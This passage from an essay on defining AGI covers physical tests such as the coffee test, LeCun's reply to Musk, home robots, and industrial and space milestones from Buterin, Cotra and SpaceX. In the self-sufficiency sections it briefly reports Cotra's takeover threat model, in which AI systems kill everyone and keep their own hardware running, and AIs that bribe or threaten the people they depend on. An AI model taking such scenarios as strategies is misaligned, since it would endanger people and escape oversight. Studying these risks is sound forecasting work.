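Metaculus's definition requires a general AI system to assemble a model car, while the Forecasting Research Institute's covers only work that is mainly non-physical. AI is much better at office work than at manual work, so a system could meet the Institute's definition long before it meets Metaculus's.

### Tests that need a body

Early descriptions of general machines usually included manual work. Gubrud's systems could take over any phase of industrial operations, and Nilsson's employment test covered cleaning. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and play office politics but also "grease a car", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

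The best-known physical test is about coffee. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that there would ever be a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup. People often credit him with the test, but J. Storrs Hall turned the remark into one at a 2009 workshop, which he describes in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, set it out as follows:

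1. The robot starts at the door of an ordinary home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers.
2. It knocks or rings, explains why it has come, and enters when invited.
3. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room.

The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues guess that a ten-year-old could pass the test in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in different kitchens.

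Hall thought the test would be hard to cheat. He argued that programmers could write most of the skills by hand, but it would be cheaper to build a coffee machine into the robot, so the only economical approach was to build a robot that could learn household chores in general. He didn't consider that a company might record people making coffee in thousands of kitchens and train a model on the recordings. The resulting robot might pass the test and be useless outside a kitchen, so passing wouldn't be sufficient evidence of AGI.

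In late 2025 a wheeled robot called Memo completed the middle steps of Hall's coffee-making test. Jacobs describes in *The age of household robots might finally be here* how Memo filled and tamped the coffee holder, locked it into an espresso machine, placed a cup, started the machine and delivered the drink. Hall's test also requires a robot to introduce itself, search a stranger's cupboards and operate whatever machine it finds there.

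Ben Goertzel proposed a different test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and gets a degree. MIRI ranks this as probably harder than the coffee test. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2014) also mentions graduating from elementary school as a test. Goertzel considers such tests fairly straightforward compared with measures of partial progress.

Goertzel's student test requires much less physical skill than the coffee test. A history student mostly reads, writes and talks, and many people get degrees online. Adams and colleagues describe a school test without a robot, in which the system appears in a real classroom as a figure on a screen, and hidden staff can see and hear for it if necessary. Goertzel's test seems mainly to measure whether a system can keep learning for several years, which a system without a body could also do.

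### LeCun's reply to Musk

On 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk wrote on X that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived", without naming the system he meant (El Cronista, 2026). Yann LeCun replied within hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reprints his post, in which he wrote that there was still no "level 5" car, meaning one that can drive itself in all conditions. Most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, he wrote, while Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without any training.

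He has used the driving example against Musk before. In April 2024, Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* reported his view that a system smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day.

One user replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This is a fair point, since a new driver knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. Seventeen years at 14 waking hours a day is about 87,000 hours. But a billion hours of driving data would be more than 11,000 times as much, so most of the gap remains. Some of that gap may come from what evolution built into the teenager's brain, which Chollet would count as prior knowledge and adjust for.

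LeCun's objection is strong against Musk's claim, because superintelligence in Bostrom's sense means greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain, and driving is an ordinary human activity. The objection is weaker against a claim of AGI, because many definitions of AGI don't cover driving.

LeCun also argues more broadly that systems trained on text will never reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports his estimate that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. The amount of visual data can't be decisive by itself, since children born blind also develop general intelligence. But they still touch things and move around, so their example doesn't show that text alone is enough.

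In a BBC interview relayed by DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente*, LeCun illustrates the problem by standing a pen on its tip. A small child knows that the pen will fall when LeCun lets go, but nobody can predict the direction. LeCun expects a language model to predict one particular outcome, probably wrongly. He wants a "world model" that predicts the fall and ignores the direction. His criticism seems unfair to language models, which can easily write that the direction is unpredictable. Building a robot that uses such knowledge to catch the pen is much harder.

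LeCun has a financial interest in the argument. His company, AMI Labs, builds world models and raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Musk, who sells both AI and cars, has a financial interest in the opposite conclusion.

### Why most definitions leave physical tasks out

Most definitions in 2026 cover only cognitive work or work at a computer. The definition in AI researcher Andrew Ng's *How to test for artificial general intelligence* covers any "intellectual task" that a human can do. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses a narrower definition that covers most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that it leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs.

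Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI. They also argue that OpenAI probably doesn't intend its Charter to cover physical work, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since slow progress alone could lead a company to close a division.

Morris and colleagues also observe that AI's physical abilities lag behind its others. This lag can't justify leaving physical abilities out of the definition, because one could exclude long-term memory on the same grounds. But Legg was already describing AGI in terms of cognitive tasks by 2008, so nobody introduced that restriction to make the chatbots of the 2020s seem closer to AGI.

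A better reason is that a person who is paralysed from the neck down doesn't lack general intelligence. They can still run a company, learn a language or do physics. One could reply, as with severe amnesia, that the standard is the range of a healthy adult and not the minimum for being intelligent, but amnesia removes a mental ability and paralysis doesn't. The example is therefore strong evidence that physical skill isn't part of intelligence. It doesn't count against a definition based on paid work, because a machine that can't lay bricks can't do a bricklayer's job, however intelligent it is.

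Some researchers think intelligence depends on having a body. Lassiter and Bent describe the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that intelligent behaviour develops through interaction with the world. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had proposed in 1976 that a system that manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligent action. Morris and colleagues allow that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge required for some cognitive tasks.

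The possibility that some cognitive tasks can't be learned without a body is a poor reason to add physical tasks to the definition. A system that can't learn those tasks will fail the cognitive tests, so a separate coffee test isn't needed to exclude it. If it passes them all, it evidently found another way to learn.

The word "cognitive" doesn't settle whether physical skills count, however. A contributor to Consciousness Online, discussing Turing's test, accepted that if recognising and manipulating objects are cognitive capacities, the test needs a robot and not just a computer. *A Definition of AGI* excludes motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Yet its tests include knowing what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, keeping track of one's location, and moving a pointer quickly and accurately. The last is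 arguably a motor skill, exercised through a very simple body.

### Understanding, control and hardware

Much of the disagreement comes from using "physical" to mean different things. It can refer to understanding the physical world, being able to control a body, or having suitable hardware, and a system can have some of these without the others.

Suppose a developer connects an AI system to a robot arm it has never used. The system moves each joint slightly, watches the result through a camera, works out what the commands do, and then makes coffee. Another system can only write instructions for the task, which are to fill the tank, put coffee in the filter and press the button.

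| | Understands the physical world | Can control a body | Owns suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directs an unfamiliar robot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only describes the task | Perhaps | No | No |

Hardware seems irrelevant to intelligence. If a developer unplugs a system's robot arm, the system can no longer make coffee, but it hasn't become less intelligent. It would be odd for a system to stop being an AGI whenever its robot broke. Hardware does greatly affect how much work gets done, so someone forecasting AGI's effect on wages would also need to count robots.

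Understanding is harder to judge in the second system, because it could have copied the recipe from a website. A tester could give the system a live view of an unfamiliar kitchen and a helper who does only what it says. If the system notices that the machine is unplugged, or that the helper is about to pour water into the bean container, it understands a good deal about kitchens. If it keeps reciting the recipe, it probably doesn't. Any definition that claims to cover what people can do with their minds should include this kind of understanding. Including it is consistent with the strongest argument for leaving bodies out, because a paralysed person could pass the test.

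Control is the part people can reasonably disagree about. Some of it is plainly intellectual, such as working out what an unfamiliar machine's commands do. Mollick found that Claude Fable 5.2 could do this for a small keyboard with lights, a knob and a joystick. Mollick knew of no public instructions, so the model had to infer the commands from the code of two companion apps. It then produced six playable games at the first attempt. But a keyboard stays still, while a robot holding a wet glass must correct its grip within a fraction of a second. A person who does this well usually can't explain how.

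A definition based on cognitive tasks can leave out that kind of quick control, but the Charter's definition, read plainly, has to include it because many people earn their living by it. Where control counts, testers could tell whether a failure comes from the AI or the hardware by having a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person can wash the glass using the robot's cameras and hands but the AI breaks it, the problem is the AI's control rather than the hardware.

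### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Home robots in 2026 show why this separation is useful. 1X's NEO robot has hands with touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, buyers who pay $20,000 for early access can schedule a human expert to supervise the robot remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. 1X evidently expects a person to succeed with the same robot where its software would struggle.

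The most informative recent result comes from Figure, a California company that published tests of its Helix 2.5 system on 17 September. Its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were not in the training data. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a similar model that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the company reported these results itself and that nobody has independently reviewed them.

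If success at each chore were independent of the others, a robot with a 56% success rate at each would finish all three on about 18% of visits. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere, so Figure's test measures how well a skill carries over to a new home, which is part of what the coffee test requires. It doesn't measure whether a robot can learn a new chore from one demonstration. Figure says general humanoid robotics isn't solved.

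Apple reported a higher success rate in November. It trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and the robot then succeeded 91% of the time in real homes it had never seen, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026). We can't tell from the two percentages which robot is better, because a success rate depends on how hard the tasks are.

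Independent benchmarks let researchers compare robots on the same tasks. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tests seven models on tasks such as putting bread on a plate, stacking a block and folding a towel, with 90 seconds for each attempt. A method called ACT succeeded in 9 of 50 trials under familiar conditions and 3 of 40 under changed ones. ACT is a baseline, so these results are poor evidence about the best robots, but they show how badly a robot can do when nobody has chosen the task to suit it.

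How well a model copes also depends on what has changed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that models built for many tasks usually cope better with new lighting or backgrounds than with a new camera position or new starting positions for the robot and objects. A person, by contrast, can still pick up a cup after tilting their head. A system that directs an unfamiliar robot would have to deal with a new camera position each time, so current models seem some way from the first case in the table.

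Robots do better in factories. BMW says that Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a ten-month pilot in 2025, or roughly one every 50 seconds. The work was useful, but it was a single job done behind safety barriers. In October Reuters covered a San Francisco company that offers house cleaning by humanoid robots. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes this as a bet that the robots can succeed where earlier automation struggled. Experts told CBS News that wider use in homes would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, 2026).

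### Driverless cars

Driving takes less general ability than it once seemed to. MIRI suggested in 2013 that an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car like Google's as a sign of AGI, since it had to act quickly in a complicated and uncertain world. Google had made the problem easier by mapping almost every road in detail beforehand.

Another of LeCun's critics, quoted by NDTV, said that "superhuman" self-driving cars were already carrying customers. Driverless taxis do carry passengers, but their operators choose where they run, so even an excellent safety record in those areas wouldn't amount to level 5. Level 5 may also demand more than a typical person can do, since most 17-year-olds would fail it if "all conditions" includes a blizzard on an unlit mountain road.

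The taxis show that machines can drive, but LeCun's stronger point is about how much data they need to learn. A better test of that would give a general model, never trained on driving, 20 hours in a car on a closed track with an instructor. An ordinary examiner would then decide whether it could drive. By Chollet's definition, a pass would be much better evidence of general intelligence than millions of safe taxi journeys by a system built for driving.

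## Whether industrial and space projects belong in the definition

Unlike driving a car or making coffee, running a steel industry or settling Mars takes more than one person. Some people connect AGI with projects of that size. If they are right, a system could match skilled adults at every office job and still be decades from counting as AGI.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has defined AGI as AI that could keep civilisation going without people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has proposed similar milestones but doesn't call them AGI. Elon Musk often mentions AGI, robots and space together, mostly to predict what his companies will build. None of these statements includes a detailed case for putting industrial or space projects in the definition, so readers have to piece one together from remarks made for other purposes.

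Disputes about the definition of AGI are not usually about industrial or space projects. Helen Toner's list of these disputes includes whether AGI covers all tasks or just cognitive ones. "All tasks" would literally include launching rockets, but people who use the phrase usually seem to mean ordinary jobs.

### AI that could carry on without people

In December 2024, Coinlive reported a post on X in which Buterin said an AI would count as AGI if, after all humans suddenly disappeared, it could continue civilisation by itself once placed in a robot body. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but thought it described what many people feel is missing from the AI they know, a tool that constantly needs human input.

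The definition doesn't specify how many robots it requires or how much of civilisation they would have to continue. Buterin presumably had a large population in mind, since one robot could not run a power grid any more than one person could. A few thousand robots that looked after one solar farm and repaired each other would be self-sufficient for a while, but most people would hesitate to call them a civilisation.

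Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a more exact milestone, which she compares to Buterin's. It consists of AI systems together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them. The whole population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human being dropped dead. In practice, the AI systems would have to:

1. repair and eventually replace the power stations, buildings and chips that keep them running;
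2. make their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips;
3. mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build somewhere to put them;
4. find new materials and sources of energy when the old ones run short, which would eventually require new science.

Cotra mentions space only in a footnote about how far this growth could go. She expects AI systems to colonise space before they reach hard physical limits, but tells readers who think this impossible to imagine growth up to the Earth's capacity instead. A population that never left the Earth could therefore still be self-sufficient.

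Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain their own hardware would soon stop working, so a takeover of that kind requires self-sufficiency. But Cotra points out that AI systems might also control the world while still relying on people for physical work, and she doesn't want anyone to wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

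### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra later divided the path to such a population into stages. In a post in Planned Obsolescence, she considers how much an industry would produce if it lost all its human workers, and separately if it lost all its machines. Farming without people would produce nothing, because tractors don't drive themselves to the fields and decide what to plant. Without modern machines, it would probably produce less than a tenth of what it does now. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farmers and tractors depend on each other.

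She then defines three thresholds. The figures here are invented, for an industry that makes 100 units a year when people and AI work together:

| Stage | Condition | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | AI produces nothing alone | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | AI produces something alone | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | Losing the AI costs more than losing the people | 40 | 30 |
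| Supremacy | Output rises when the people leave | 105 | 10 |

Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow down a good chess computer or make it play worse. Cotra applies the three thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones. AI production includes chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power stations. She thought AI research was already very close to adequacy, and expected it to reach parity perhaps a couple of years after that, then supremacy within another year. She expected AI production to follow, mainly as companies built enough robots and put AI in control of them.

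People might not notice when an industry reaches adequacy. A company has no reason to send its researchers home to test whether its AI could continue the work, even poorly, without them, so the first system able to do so would probably keep working under supervision.

Only the last milestone, supremacy in AI production, involves space. Cotra thinks reaching it would take such varied physical and scientific skills that AI would also beat people at practically any physical goal whose success an alien could judge. Her examples include sending something into space, mining ore and terraforming a planet (making it habitable for people). In her view, humans would be "worse than useless" at contributing.

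The inference from chip-making to space travel needs some support. Landing on Mars involves problems that no chip factory has, so a system that had only learned to run factories might be poor at it. Cotra can reply that supremacy in AI research would have come first, and that the resulting systems would learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need. That seems plausible, but then fast learning is what would make them good at spaceflight, and a tester could look for fast learning directly without waiting for a space mission.

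Buterin's definitions fit the same scale quite well. His definition of AGI is close to adequacy across the economy. He defines superintelligence as the point when people no longer add anything to productivity, which is supremacy on this scale. He also uses chess as an example.

### Musk on robots that build

Musk made his clearest statement about AGI and physical work in early 2026. The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports his prediction that Tesla would be one of several companies to build AGI, and probably the first to build it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form". "Atom-shaping" probably refers to AI that moves ordinary objects, since Musk was talking about a humanoid robot, although the newspaper takes it to mean manipulating matter at the atomic level.

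His wording is evidence against making physical skill part of the definition. Saying that Tesla may be the first to make AGI in humanoid form implies that another company could make AGI in some other form.

According to Finviz (2026), Musk predicted in February that Tesla's Optimus robot would become the first von Neumann machine and could found a civilisation by itself on "any viable planet". A von Neumann machine can build copies of itself, and is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied such machines. Musk was answering a software developer who had asked whether launching terawatts of AI computing every year was how self-copying space probes would start.

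What Musk predicts would be harder than what Buterin requires, because Buterin's robots would already have mines, roads and spare parts, while Musk's would have to start with only what they had brought. Musk did not mention AGI in the prediction, however. Home robots in 2026 still often fail to tidy a living room. If robots did build a civilisation on another planet without human help, almost everyone would agree that the AI running them was general, but a definition of AGI need not require that achievement.

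### The Kardashev scale

Much of what Musk says about AI and space concerns energy. He often refers to the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation uses the power available on its planet, Type II the whole output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. Robert Bryce estimates about 10²⁶ watts for Type II and 10³⁶ for Type III. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, so it would need about five trillion times as much to reach Type II.

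The usual idea for reaching Type II is a Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. It would probably be a huge swarm of solar collectors orbiting the star rather than a solid shell, which would be extremely hard to keep in place.

The scale measures energy, not intelligence. Plants and algae capture several times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses, without any intelligence. A civilisation that learned to do the same work with half the electricity would move down the scale, even though it had become better at engineering.

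Musk does connect industrial and space projects with intelligence. According to Business Today, he wrote in June that using a millionth of the Sun's power for AI would give much more than a million times the intelligence of all humanity. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 10²⁰ watts. Eight billion human brains at 20 watts each use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, so the AI would have about 600 million times as much power. Even if computers needed 600 times as much power as a brain to do the same thinking, the AI would do about a million times as much thinking as humanity.

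The arithmetic is reasonable, but it measures the amount of thinking and gives little information about its range. A swarm of satellites around the Sun, all running Deep Blue, would use a great deal of power but could only play chess.

When someone asked how to capture so much power, Musk said that it would require making solar panels and radiators on the Moon and firing them into deep space with a mass driver, a kind of electromagnetic launcher. In this plan, the industry on the Moon would supply AI with electricity regardless of how capable the AI was.

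Musk gave more practical reasons in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, because a solar panel there produces about five times as much power as on the ground and needs no batteries for the night. Patel objected that energy is only 10–15% of the total cost of a data centre. Musk replied that the real problem was getting enough electricity, since power stations are slow to build and permits for large solar farms are hard to get. These arguments apply regardless of what the AI in the data centre can do.

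Some of Musk's later remarks are more ambitious. Mother Jones reported in October that the website of Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are building in Texas, expresses the hope of becoming "a galactic civilization". Musk had also written that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great "success condition for a biological bootloader". He uses the bootloader, the small program that starts up a computer, as a metaphor for humanity, so he was proposing a test of whether humanity had succeeded, not of whether a machine was intelligent.

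### What SpaceX has told investors and regulators

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. Its filings are a good place to look for a formal connection between AI and space, because lawyers check the wording and the company defines its terms.

The glossary of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines artificial intelligence as technology that lets machines learn, comprehend reality, solve complex problems, be creative, make critical decisions and act with growing autonomy. The definition doesn't mention space or human-level ability, and the glossary has no entry for AGI or superintelligence. It does have entries for "Kardashev Type II" and "orbital AI compute", which is computing equipment on satellites that use solar power. The entry closest to an AGI milestone is for Macrohard, a planned platform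 that would create a software company run entirely by AI. This goal doesn't depend on spaceflight and resembles the last of OpenAI's five stages.

SpaceX connects AI with the Moon and Mars in its summary for investors. It believes a base on the Moon would allow AI computing to grow by terawatts a year and help establish a civilisation on Mars. It also expects AI to speed up space exploration. On this account, AI and the space industry help each other, as steel and railways did, without either being part of the other's definition.

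According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, and called them the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". If each satellite produced 100 kilowatts, a million of them would produce 10¹¹ watts. A Kardashev II civilization would need about a million billion times as much power.

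Musk's pay package contains the only formal milestone about Mars. Fortune (2026) reports that he will receive a billion SpaceX shares if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and there is a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. A further award depends on data centres in space, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026). The Mars condition counts human inhabitants, though headlines about the awards can make it sound like an AI target because the same company makes both rockets and AI. Human engineers could meet the condition without using AI, and robots that built and ran a city for themselves would not count towards the million.

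SpaceX is also much less confident in its legal warnings than Musk is in public. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) describes an earlier filing in which SpaceX warned that orbital data centres and settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable. American law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't show that SpaceX expects to fail, but it does show that many things besides the quality of an AI would affect the outcome.

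### The case for including such projects

Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence offers the best starting point for someone who wants to put these projects in the definition. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. General intelligence is the ability to reach goals in a wide range of environments.
2. Building an industrial economy or settling a planet demands a wider range of skills than any other goal.
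3. A system's success or failure at such a project therefore shows whether it has general intelligence.

The opening claim is a respectable definition, but it supports the argument less than one might expect. Mars is only one environment, and Legg and Hutter's formula halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. At 30 bits the weight is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Thirty bits is less than a computer normally uses to store four letters of text, and a description of Mars with its dust storms, soil chemistry and gravity would surely be far longer. A system that could do everything except settle Mars would therefore lose almost nothing from its score, unless someone chose a reference machine on which Mars had a very short description.

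Complicated environments matter together even if each counts for very little, because a system that failed in all of them would lose a noticeable part of its score. But the evidence has to come from many different environments, and there is no special reason to include a Mars project among them. Changing the weights to favour complex environments would give a Mars project slightly more weight, but it would also raise the weight of every other complicated project.

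The claim about skills seems partly right. An AI population that had to survive alone would face an enormous variety of problems. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables. If no one could help, a gap in any essential skill might eventually stop the whole system.

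The variety is still narrower than it looks, because much human work exists only to look after other humans. There would be no work for nurses, primary school teachers or divorce lawyers after everyone had died. A population of AI systems could keep its mines and power stations running but be very bad at comforting a frightened child. It would still satisfy Buterin's definition, even though it lacked some of the social abilities in Burnell and colleagues' framework.

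A more serious problem is that no individual human could pass a test that requires such projects. SpaceX was founded in 2002 and took a whole company's work to first reach orbit in 2008. No employee could have designed the engines, welded the tanks, written the software and raised the money alone. If AGI means roughly the ability of a person, a test that every person fails sets the wrong standard. People pass such tests only as organisations, using machinery and written knowledge left by earlier generations.

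A defender could more fairly compare a population of AI systems with a population of people, and humanity as a whole does keep itself going. But this comparison measures how well a large group can divide up work more than how capable each member is. A society of fairly ordinary people can make computer chips because a few thousand of them have each spent years learning one part of the process. By the same reasoning, a society of narrow AI systems might make chips even if each system could do only its own part of the work.

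### What success and failure would show

Failure at a huge project is poor evidence against general intelligence because a project can fail for many other reasons. Suppose two companies build identical AI systems, but only one company has the money, rockets and launch permission needed to settle Mars. A test that requires settling Mars would give the identical systems different results, as would a profit threshold.

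A Mars mission would also depend on when the system was finished. Earth and Mars are well placed for travel only about every 26 months, so a system finished just after a launch opportunity would have to wait about two years for the next one, however intelligent it was. An AGI finished in January 2026 would also have lacked a suitable rocket, because SpaceX's Starship had not yet carried a payload into orbit.

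People can also fail the self-sufficiency test because they lack knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories working again, because so much of what those workers know has never been written down. If he is right, the remaining people would fail this part of the test for a long time, even though they are generally intelligent.

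Cotra answers that companies would train AI systems on this unwritten knowledge beforehand, because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. That may well be true, but a system that worked out the settings for every machine from a textbook and a few failed batches would give much better evidence of general intelligence than one that had learned them in training.

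Success is stronger evidence than failure, as long as people didn't do the difficult parts. Narrow automation can already land used boosters, and a project with thousands of engineers could combine many such systems without any of them being general. Without human help, a collection of narrow systems would have much more trouble handling unexpected problems.

Suppose an AGI has a 2% chance of settling Mars unaided within ten years, and a collection of narrow systems has a 0.1% chance. For someone who starts with a 20% probability that the system is an AGI, success would raise that probability to 83%, while failure would lower it only to 19.7%. These numbers are guesses, but as with rediscovering general relativity, failure is weak evidence against AGI because even a very capable system would probably not settle Mars in ten years. Success in a project like this could be good evidence of AGI,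 but a definition should not require it.

### Capability and deployment

Buterin assumes that the AI gets robot bodies and considers what it could do with them, while Cotra's milestone requires the robots to exist already and to be working in the right places. A sufficiently capable AI might therefore meet Buterin's definition but miss Cotra's milestone if companies still used people to repair power stations.

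Morris and colleagues would see this dependence on deployment as a flaw in a definition of AGI, because they want to judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Cotra considers it "a feature rather than a bug" in a milestone meant for forecasting. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate their work as fast as they can once the technology allows it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who disagrees has a substantially different view of the future, and a forecast that ignored deployment would not show the disagreement.

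Her debate with Lee supports this. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. But Cotra recalls him saying in an earlier exchange that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years. If they had been asked only about those abilities, they might have seemed close to agreement.

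Lee's doubts are mostly about making and maintaining robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots that carried lunches around a university. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but they are still uncommon. He suspects that repairs, human maintenance and low profits held them back. He also thinks a fixed machine that does 90% of a job, with a person to bring it the parts, will often be cheaper than a humanoid robot that does all of it.

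Building enough robots could by itself cause a long delay. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year, assuming none wore out. It would take that long even if an AI were ready to control all of them on the first day. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots.

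Cotra suggests that very intelligent systems could design small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would avoid the need for humanoid robots and their factories. Lee thinks this would probably take decades of new research. This part of Cotra's forecast has the least evidence behind it, but it also depends most on how intelligent the systems are.

Replacing the robots with people would test an AI's ability without waiting for hardware. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. A modest experiment might give an AI full control of one small factory for a year, with unskilled helpers who follow its instructions but never offer advice. If the factory kept working through breakdowns and shortages, that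 would be good evidence that the AI understood industrial work, but it wouldn't show whether robots could do the physical work.

Cotra would also like researchers to count how many people the current AI population depends on. She guesses tens of millions, and Lee agreed. A fall to a few thousand would matter a great deal for safety, since an AI might be able to bribe or threaten that many people. The count could fall because AI had become more capable or because companies had bought more specialised machines, so it would measure dependence better than intelligence.

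### The role each project plays

Some writers treat industrial growth as a result of advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses an "industrial explosion" after AI matches human cognition. On that view, AGI or something like it would already exist when the new factories were built, and the number of factories would depend on how people and machines used that AI.

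The projects that people connect with AGI therefore play quite different roles:

| Project | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that carries on civilisation without people | Definition of AGI | Buterin offers it as one |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Nearly sufficient sign | It needs very broad ability, though not every social skill |
| Robots that build a civilisation on another planet unaided | Nearly sufficient sign | Narrow systems would be very unlikely to manage it |
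| Spaceflight and terraforming better than people can do | Consequence | Cotra infers this from supremacy in AI production |
| Industrial explosion | Consequence | It follows AI that already matches human cognition |
| Mars colony of a million people | None | It is a condition of Musk's pay, and people could build it without AI |
| Data centres in orbit, solar panels made on the Moon | Supply of computing power | They would power any AI, whatever its abilities |

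Buterin's definition of AGI expresses something that many people want from the term, but it combines intelligence with independence from human labour. Someone who uses it will predict much later dates for AGI than someone who means a system that can do cognitive work. "Self-sufficient AI" seems a better name for what he describes, because people wouldn't confuse it with a chatbot that passes exams.

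Definitions based on paid work have more reason to include industrial work than space work. On a plain reading, OpenAI's Charter covers mining and welding, but as separate jobs, and it doesn't require any system to run the whole economy alone. The Space Foundation put the global space economy at $613 billion in 2024, roughly 0.6% of world GDP, so a system could fail at all space work and still do most economically valuable work.

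## Claims that AGI has arrived, and whether there is a line to cross

Within a few days in September 2026, the president of OpenAI welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and the chief executive of Nvidia announced that "AGI has arrived", both referring to GPT-6 Astra. Others made the same claim about far weaker systems in 2023, and many researchers still reject it. Readers can't judge such a claim without knowing what the speaker means by AGI, and several of these speakers didn't explain.

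### Language models as already general

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford published an essay arguing that AGI was already here. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they based this claim on large language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of performance. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Developers train such models to predict the next word, and doing that well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. He therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do much else. People are different, since brain damage can destroy someone's language and leave their mathematics or chess intact. He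 answers that language isn't cleanly separated from other abilities in language models, so people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

This is a coherent use of "general", but a model that accepts any request can't necessarily do what is asked. A weak model asked to audit a company's accounts will produce something that looks like an audit. Under a definition with no standard of performance, that attempt counts towards generality, which implies that models crossed the line years before Astra.

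Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a related case in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. They argued that current models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, including Turing's, and that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every field, since no person has either. This is a good reply to anyone who would disqualify a system for a single failure, but it works less well for abilities that nearly everyone has. An intelligent adult may know no law, but very few forget everything that happened last week. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

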